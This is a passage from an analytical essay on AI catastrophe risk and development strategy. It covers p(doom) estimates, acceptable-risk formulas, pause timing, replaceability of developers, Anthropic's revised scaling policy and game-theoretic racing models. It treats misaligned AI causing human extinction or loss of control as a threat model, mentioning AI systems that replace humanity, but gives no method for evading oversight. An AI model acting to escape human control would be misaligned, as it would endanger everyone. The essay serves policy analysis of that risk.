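Christiano's Hinton Lectures give a real example of estimates that depend on what people do. His coin-flip estimate assumed the fastest course of development. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) also covers a less reckless course, on which he thinks the risk “remains exceptionally high” even with realistic policy responses. He gave no number for that course, and said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could provide one.

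His coin-flip estimate for the fastest course is 35 percentage points above his September average of 15%. This suggests that taking the fastest course instead of the expected one could add as much as 35 points to the risk, or somewhat less if part of the gap reflects his growing worry. Even half of that would be a very large effect for policy to have, and someone who believed in it would have good reason to want a slowdown.

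Christiano's conditional estimates are much more informative than a single p(doom), but they are not enough for one person to decide what to do. The difference between them depends on what all the developers and governments do together, and any one person controls a tiny part of that. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, and he sits on the safety committee of a company he wants to slow. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project works outside the industry and has written a plan for governments. It puts the chance that misaligned AI causes literal extinction at 10 to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026). Christiano and Kokotajlo may have different opportunities, or different views of where one more person can do the most good.

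"The risk with a pause" also depends on which pause it is. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh’s Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarises an interview in which Christiano worried that the leading companies' security is too weak for a late slowdown. If a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety reasons, somebody might well steal it or the techniques behind it. He therefore wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Two campaigners who both support a pause could have quite different values for P if one means a pause now and the other means a pause at the last moment.

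### Amodei's rejection of the dice

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea that the risk of disaster is fixed. He recalls that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, some people imagined that building it was like rolling “a set of grim cosmic dice” with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls this view fundamentally wrong, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore had to consider how to build AI as well as whether to build it. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks very small.

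He is clearly right on the general point, and most of his opponents would agree, since nobody would campaign for a pause if the probability of disaster were fixed. But if his 25% from September 2025 still stands, his optimism about good choices implies a substantial chance of bad ones. Suppose "very small" means 1%, and bad choices lead to disaster half the time. He must then put the chance of bad choices at about 49% to reach 25% overall. Even if bad choices always led to disaster, he would have to put it at 24%. On his view, then, the 25% is largely a judgement about how people will behave, including his competitors and perhaps his own company.

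When a risk depends on people's choices, it still has to be compared across all of those choices, including not building. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses this point to criticize a promise in Amodei's essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Häggström, a mathematician, assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control, and calculates that the promise would delay that loss by 84 days. He says he would normally be delighted with three extra months of life, but that Amodei could also abandon the project rather than go ahead with or without the delay.

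Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop the car. The comparison fits humanity as a whole better than it fits one company, because a company has competitors and, in Amodei's view, Anthropic's conduct affects theirs. Häggström responds with the moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. Anyone who accepts that principle can decide to stop without predicting how competitors would react, but Amodei evidently doesn't accept it, so his choice depends on their reactions.

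He does compare building the technology with not building it. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had sought a middle way. In November he added that a company run this way could reduce the overall risk “compared to what it would be if we didn't exist”. This is a claim about marginal risk, which is the kind of claim that can justify a choice. He also says that Anthropic can pull its rivals towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but that its lead speeds up the field. He believes the benefit outweighs the harm and cites the company's record, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

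Amodei's view of a pause is harder to classify because he calls it “both infeasible and undesirable”, and these claims concern different quantities in the example. If a pause is infeasible, q is low and nobody can raise it much. If it is undesirable, P is no better than N, or the lost benefits outweigh the difference. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an objection to a pause they ignore but has little force against one that binds them too. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, he would differ from the campaigners mainly over politics. If he said no, even a successful campaign would not produce an outcome he wanted.

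Finally, the risk in a world where Anthropic had never existed is the wrong comparison for deciding what the company should do now. Anthropic may have raised the risk by entering the race and still be lowering it by staying, since its rivals would keep any speed they gained from its entry even if it left. Or its early influence on safety may have done a great deal of good, while its present work mostly speeds up the race.

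## How much risk is acceptable, and for what gain

The builder and the campaigner in the last example wanted only to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Real builders also want AI's potential benefits, such as cures for diseases and much greater wealth, and some would accept a sizeable risk to get them. A person's acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in return for AI's benefits. If builders have higher thresholds than campaigners, the two groups could agree on p(doom) and every other fact and still choose opposite strategies.

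### The simplest threshold

Suppose the only choice is between building advanced AI and never building it. Let G be the gain if AI goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against a world without it. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building brings an expected gain of (1 − p)G and an expected loss of pL. Building pays when the expected gain is larger, which means when

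p < G/(G + L)

Someone who thinks the gain would be half as large as the loss would accept a risk of up to one third. Someone who thinks it would be only a twentieth as large would accept a risk of up to about 5%. If both put the risk at 20%, the first would support building AI and the second would oppose it, solely because they value the outcomes differently. The first could support building even with a higher estimate of the risk than the second, such as 30% compared with 6%.

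To justify their work with this formula, builders would have to believe that G is at least a ninth of L if the risk is 10%, and at least a third of L at Amodei's 25%. A third is a lot if L includes the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations. People who expect a world without AI to go badly can more easily believe that G is large enough, because for them G is larger and L is smaller.

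### Aaronson's 2% and Jones's range

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02. By the formula, a threshold of 2% means that he values those answers about one forty-ninth as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

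Some readers took the 2% for his p(doom). In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had never said so, but his separate estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also around 2%. He saw a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He already thought an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much more likely than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers unrelated to AI. His G therefore includes the chance that AI prevents one of those catastrophes, which is worth far more than answers to questions. He favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

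If the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe for the sake of knowledge is 2%, someone with a p(doom) of 10% could not justify building AI for that reason. They would have to expect much larger benefits, and economic models give some idea of how large.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, compared with never using the AI. The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds so much less than the one before that wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

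| Curvature (γ) | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The middle column falls steeply because of the ceiling. If γ is 2 and, as Jones assumes, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, even unlimited wealth would make life only one sixth better than it is today. G is then a sixth of L, so the threshold is one seventh, or about 14%. Jones's threshold for immediate unlimited consumption is lower, at 7.1%, because ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain without AI.

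Longer lives do not lose their value in this way, so the thresholds in the last column are much higher. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should build at every value of γ if AI would halve the death rate, but only at the lowest value if it would merely make people rich. Two people with the same values who both put the risk at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to build because one expects more from AI in medicine.

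Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than he would.

### When the alternative is delay

These thresholds apply to a choice between building and never building, but most campaigners ask for a pause. A pause puts off the benefits of AI without giving them up. Let D be the cost of waiting and, as before, let P be the risk of catastrophe with a pause and N the risk without one. If the world builds the technology either way, sooner or later, a pause is better than carrying on when

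(N − P)(G + L) > D

The choice depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. If G is 1 and L is 2, then for the person whose threshold is one third and who puts the risk at 20%, building now is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which is better than never building. If a pause would cut the risk to 10%, building afterwards is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7. This person should therefore support the pause unless the losses from waiting exceed 0.3, even though they would accept a 20% risk if the alternative were a permanent ban.

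In *AI pause can be the best course of action* (2024), Lukas Gloor put the risk of AI catastrophe at 70%, but was frustrated that people argued so much about its level and so little about whether a pause would lower it. He wrote that even if the risk were only 5%, a five-year pause would clearly be right if there were a robust argument that it would cut the risk to 4%, even though some people would die preventable deaths in the meantime.

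One reader replied that the timing of a campaign matters too. If campaigners tried to stop a model, failed, and nothing terrible happened, people might laugh at the idea of a pause later, when one was needed. This argument could lead someone to delay campaigning for a pause they support, while another person with the same estimate campaigns now.

Whether Gloor's example works depends on whose lives count. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about 310 million in five years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million of the people now alive, on average. If only they count, and if AI would otherwise have prevented all of those 310 million deaths, the pause leads to nearly four times as many deaths as it prevents. It would break even if AI could have prevented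 only about a quarter of them. That is not a very pessimistic assumption, since new treatments take time to develop and reach patients.

Gloor's conclusion also holds if future people count. One percentage point of extinction risk outweighs 310 million lives if extinction would end or prevent more than 31 billion lives. That is about 23 billion more than are alive now, and at roughly 130 million births a year, those 23 billion people would be born in less than two centuries.

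### Barnett's case for the living

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for faster AI development mainly because billions of people alive today could gain better medicine and greater prosperity. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

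At Bostrom's rate the figure would be about 620 million, but the conclusion is the same with either figure. If AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. Barnett would accept a delay that cuts the risk by ten points a year but rejects one that cuts it by a tenth of a point. Gloor's pause would cut it by a fifth of a point a year, which is also too little by this measure.

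Barnett has to explain why the lives of future generations don't outweigh the benefits of faster progress. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would prevent far more than 10²³ future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress. If L is that large, the acceptable-risk threshold is practically zero, and a year's delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk of extinction by less than a trillionth of a percentage point.

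Barnett mainly replies that this argument suits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He considers that outcome a disaster for the eight billion people alive, though not the loss of the whole future. He also thinks it absurd to make large sacrifices now for effects over billions of years that nobody can predict.

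The point about prediction is weaker for extinction than for most policies, since extinction predictably leaves no human beings. Barnett's argument therefore depends on the claim that a civilisation of AI systems would be an adequate replacement. Some people doubt that such systems would be conscious, and if they were not, nobody would be there to enjoy the future. Barnett thinks this objection rests on a confusion about consciousness. But someone who agrees with him may still not want the future to belong to systems with goals no human intended.

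This difference in values could divide people with the same p(doom) more sharply than any difference in courage or caution. Barnett, however, thinks that the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would do little to lower it, so he would have reason to oppose a pause even if he cared a great deal about future generations.

### One starting risk, several best delays

People can agree on the risk and on whose lives count and still want delays of different lengths. In a recent paper, Bostrom considers only people who already exist and asks how long they should wait for safety work to make superintelligence less dangerous. He finds that, for the same starting risk, the best delay depends on how fast safety work reduces that risk. Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, while intermediate rates favour the longest waits.

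A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers launched it today, and that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths from other causes. Until then, an average person has about a 0.8% chance of dying each year. The best delay, in whole years, is the one that gives that person the greatest chance of living to see a successful launch.

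| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 10 years | 7% |
| 50% | 4 years | 1.25% |
| 90% | 2 years | 0.2% |

People who share a p(doom) of 20% and want to save as many living people as possible could still recommend anything from an immediate launch to a ten-year pause if they disagree about how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If it removes only 2% of the risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that year. If it removes 90% each year, two years of waiting are enough, and a third would gain almost nothing.

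In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people, but thought doing so might be one part of a more plausible view. Including future generations would generally favour longer delays, as long as the extra safety work kept reducing the risk.

### Whether anyone may take the risk for others

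All of these calculations weigh some people's gains against other people's deaths. Many opponents of the AI companies object to that in principle, because they think nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others without their consent, however large the expected benefit. Véliz's complaint about who makes the decisions is a form of this objection, which also explains part of Häggström's anger in *Full speed ahead*. He writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on the race to superintelligence, and therefore on whether Häggström, who is 58, will live to be 65. He abhors the case for acceleration that he sees in recent writing by both Amodei and Bostrom.

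Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The comparison supports his point that waiting is dangerous too, but it leaves out consent. A patient can refuse surgery, and a surgeon who operated on her anyway could not excuse himself by proving that he had raised her life expectancy. With superintelligence, a few developers would impose the risk on everyone, with or without their consent.

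The objection that people haven't consented to the risk can't be absolute, because drivers, airlines and power stations all impose some risk on people who never agreed to it. Societies allow this because the risks are small, the benefits are widely shared, and public authorities set limits. A 10% chance of killing everyone is not small by any ordinary standard, and AI companies largely set their own limits. A government could authorise the risk on its citizens' behalf, which would answer part of the objection, but it could not do so for the rest of the world.

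Aaronson responded to the question of who gave OpenAI the right to release its models by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars. This is a fair reply from someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2%, but a poor one from someone who puts it at 10% or 25%, and even 2% is far more than anyone feared from the printing press. He also asked what right anyone would have to take the technology away now that the world has seen what it can do. That question is harder to answer, because a pause is also imposed on people who have not agreed to it.

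Builders and others who want to go faster reply that some sick people would die during a delay, and that the sick have not consented to that either. Aaronson cites the campaign against nuclear power as a warning. He writes that the activists were sure they were saving the world, but that by making nuclear power slow and expensive they forced greater reliance on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis.

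The opponents can answer that killing people is morally different from failing to save them. This answer works well for a company that decides not to build, but less well for a government that forbids everyone else to build, because the government would be blocking a possible cure. Even so, a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed if people regret it. That makes a pause easier to defend to people who haven't been consulted, at least while they might still be.

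Someone who accepts the consent objection may not change strategy even if the gain G rises or p falls from 20% to 10%. PauseAI's appeal to people with any p(doom) makes most sense as an objection of this kind.

### Builders who reject the trade

The people who most openly defend risking catastrophe for AI's benefits do not have high estimates of the risk, so differences in risk tolerance explain the builders less well than one might expect. Aaronson's estimate was 2%, and Barnett calls the risk very low. Amodei, whose estimate is 25%, comes closer to accepting a high risk for the benefits, since one of his reasons for building AI is that the benefits would otherwise be lost. But he also argues that Anthropic lowers the total risk, which he would hardly need to do if he thought the benefits alone were worth it.

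Others who help to build the technology agree with the campaigners about how much risk the benefits justify, and would apparently choose a slower race over the present one. Carlsmith puts the risk in double digits, does not think the benefits justify it, and supports restraint in developing more capable systems. Christiano also favours a slowdown, as do many of the developers' staff, by Marks's account. Carlsmith still joined Anthropic, partly because he expects other developers to carry on with or without it.

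## Whether someone else would build it anyway

Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic depends on a prediction about what other people will do. In his post about the decision, he wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". If someone else would, closing Anthropic would leave the world in roughly as much danger as before.

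What he is predicting is replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or company withdrew. Builders argue from it in four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI fairly soon, whatever any one company does.
2. If one company withdrew, its rivals would reach the same point only slightly later.
3. Most of the danger would therefore exist without that company.
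4. So people should judge the company by its marginal risk, or how much it changes the total.

All four steps can be true without giving anyone a reason to build. If a rival would replace a company perfectly, the company neither raises nor lowers the risk by taking part. To justify building, the company also has to be safer than whoever would take its place.

Suppose a company has a chance w of being the one that builds the decisive system. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if it does, b the risk if its replacement does, and r the amount by which its presence raises the risk for everyone, for instance by speeding up the race. Its marginal risk is then

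w(a − b) + r

If w is 25%, a is 14%, b is 20% and r is zero, the company lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points. If r is 2 points instead, the company raises it by half a point. The second step of the argument amounts to a claim that r is close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to employees. A commentary NDTV carried in September 2026 predicted that companies would replace the staff who quit over safety. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He adds that this doesn't settle whether he should work there, since one person's work can do good inside a company that does harm.

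### From Altman's email to Anthropic's policy

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. He and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December.

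Altman went straight from claiming that nobody could stop AI to suggesting that his own side should build it. But even if AI was bound to arrive eventually, a new competitor could make it arrive sooner, or make Google less careful. He was also deciding whether to start a race with a company he saw as the clear leader. Adding a competitor probably changes more when there is one clear leader than in a crowded field, so the replaceability argument was weaker for OpenAI in 2015 than it is for any single company now.

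In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

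The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing. They concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
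| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it significantly reduces risk and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

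Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it.

If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case and relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, it needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. It must also publish an account of how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

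Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes much of what the critics dispute. If Anthropic's progress makes OpenAI or Google move faster, some of the risk from their systems is avoidable, and Anthropic should count it as part of r. A company could honestly show that its models add little risk beyond what its rivals' models already pose, without having examined how much it contributed to the risk from those rivals.

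An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. Even with that escape clause, promising to stop while reserving the right to change the policy is different from promising to stop only if rivals are careful or far behind.

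### How far behind the followers are

Measuring the gap between developers gives a rough test of the second step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model has held it for about seven weeks.

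| Who withdraws | Who carries on | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Its closest rivals | About seven weeks (median time a model leads) |
| All companies that keep their best models closed | Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Four months on average since January 2026 |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | Seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 |

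Epoch AI published the estimate for open-weight models in May 2026. Its Chinese figures run to about the end of 2025. The seven-week figure is only a rough guide to the delay, since some of the models that took the lead may have come from the company that already held it.

The leading companies are even closer in user ratings. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports scores from a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, so its answers would still beat Anthropic's about 39% of the time.

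These figures support the second step for any one company. If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI had left in the spring of 2026, the other three would probably have reached the same capabilities within a couple of months. The support is weaker if several companies leave together. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, and investors fund them partly because the leaders have shown what is possible. A company that stays seven months behind while another advances the frontier might need much longer than that to make the same progress alone, so the gaps are better read as the shortest plausible delays.

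Even a seven-week delay may matter when the risk is this large. If safety work removes a tenth of a 20% risk each year, seven more weeks of it lower the risk by about 0.27 percentage points, or roughly 22 million expected deaths among people now alive. The full gain requires the company's safety researchers to keep working elsewhere. A builder could accept this and still think that staying does more good, because in the earlier example being safer than the replacement lowered the risk by 1.5 points.

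### Whether newcomers sped up the field

Several of today's competitors were founded in response to an existing one. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had received Altman's email, founded xAI in 2023. If each new company made the others hurry, people who had earlier argued that someone else would build it anyway helped create the competitors that the argument refers to.

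The timing fits this suspicion without proving it. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. No model has led for nearly as long since. However, spending on AI was also growing very quickly in those years, and Google would have been trying to catch OpenAI even without Anthropic.

The clearest change of pace came from a new technique rather than a new company. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 in December 2024, and Google passed it with 144.63 the following March. This could mean that a single company more than doubled the speed of the field, or that others were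 so close behind that they would soon have found the same method. We can't tell which is right from the dates, because nobody knows when Google would have had its own reasoning model if OpenAI had never released one.

Builders do not claim that r is exactly zero. Carlsmith counts Anthropic's "marginal role in exacerbating race dynamics, accelerating timelines" among the company's downsides. Like Amodei, he thinks the benefits are larger, but he does not estimate the size of either.

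### A model of racing and caution

A competitor can also raise the risk without speeding anything up, by making the others less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

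A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

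s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, more teams mean less safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

If one of those five teams withdraws, the risk falls from 80% to 75% because the other four can be more careful, even though the withdrawal delays nothing in the model. If one of two teams withdraws, the other has no competitor and takes full precautions, so the risk falls from 50% to zero. If one of ten withdraws, the risk falls by only about 1 point. Someone who asks only how long a withdrawal would delay the technology misses this reduction in risk.

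Whether more competitors increase the danger depends on what the teams know and on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The next table gives the risk of disaster when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
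| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

When every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. The 2026 leaderboards look uncomfortably like this, because everyone can see how close the top companies are. In this model, the narrow gaps that make one company easy to replace also make the race dangerous.

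Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always cost speed, that only the winner's safety matters, and that the teams choose once, without responding to one another. They also assume that every team is equally hostile to its rivals and equally afraid of disaster. No team in the model cares more about safety than its competitors, as Anthropic says it does, so the model can't show whether adding such a team would help. It does show that a newcomer with the same motives as the others can raise the risk even if it doesn't bring the technology any closer.

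Some experimental evidence suggests that competition changes how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also increased the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices could come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only from a taste for risk. Participants endangered only themselves, though, while a developer taking similar risks would also endanger its rivals and everyone else.

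### An argument that every competitor can use

OpenAI can argue that Google would build powerful AI anyway, Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI, and all the American companies can say it of China. Each may be right that its own withdrawal would change little. Suppose four companies are equally advanced, and powerful AI would be delayed by only a few weeks if any one of them stopped. If all four stopped together, the delay would last at least until the next group caught up, and if that group stopped too, the technology might not arrive at all. The joint delay could therefore be much longer than the four individual delays added together, so the companies can create nearly all of the danger together even though each is right that stopping alone would make little difference.

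Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the last claim is right, a company that keeps building because it expects its rivals to continue is helping to make that prediction come true. Some people would refuse to take part even if their refusal changed nothing, because they object to being complicit.

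Whether a rival would keep building depends partly on what it sees others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but every advance of the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too.

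If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop racing at the latest when the yearly risk of disaster reaches the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by continuing alone. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and want to stop too, so the race ends and nobody takes its place. That point can come very late. If continuing alone would raise profits by 20% a year, the firms may carry on until the risk of disaster is about 20% a year.

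The result changes if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, or if each firm thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop. In either case, both may race until disaster is certain. Learning sooner doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh leave out pauses that a company can end, such as the one Irving proposes, and firms that care about anything besides profit.

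Two of the people others might name as "someone else" have said they would rather not race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too and that it would be better for the world. Eleven years earlier, Altman had wanted to build advanced AI before Google did.

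Amodei replies to the critics that no single company can act on this preference alone. He said it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and until there is one, Anthropic can decide only what Anthropic does. One company stopping would not make the others stop. The builders most willing to stop are probably also the most careful, so if they leave one by one, the less careful ones will continue the race. According to the commentary on NDTV, some builders also fear that a competitor would secretly break any agreement.

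The reply that someone else would build it anyway is strong if at least one capable rival would continue regardless, but weak if rivals are waiting for one another to stop, as Hassabis's answer suggests some may be. In the low-trust case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is right that its rival may never stop, but continuing to race also leads to disaster.

Carlsmith accepts the reply for now. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally and turn entirely to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure. A reader asked him what conditions would justify leaving, and whether investors would simply replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. Carlsmith names no conditions in his post, and Anthropic's policy doesn't commit the company to leaving a race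 that its rivals continue.

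## How much difference a careful developer can make

A person can believe that nobody will stop the race to superintelligence and still refuse to join it, because joining helps only if a careful developer's good influence outweighs the harm it does by intensifying the race.

If a company adds 1 percentage point to a 20% risk through competition, its good influence has to remove more than 1 point, a twentieth of the original risk, to do any net good. It could do that by winning the race with a safer system. But any one company will probably not win, so builders also point to their influence on everyone else. They publish safety research, rivals copy their practices, and regulators learn from their evidence. Worried employees can also steer the company from inside.

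### The size of the claim

The earlier formula for marginal risk can include this influence. As before, w is the chance that the company builds the decisive system, a is the risk of catastrophe if it does, b is the risk if a rival does, and r is the risk its presence adds through competition. Its safety advantage is b − a. Suppose that rivals copy a share f of that advantage. The company then lowers the total risk when

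(w + (1 − w)f)(b − a) > r

The table shows the safety advantage, in percentage points, at which a company that adds 1 point through competition breaks even.

| Chance of building the decisive system | Rivals copy nothing | Rivals copy a quarter | Rivals copy half | Rivals copy everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

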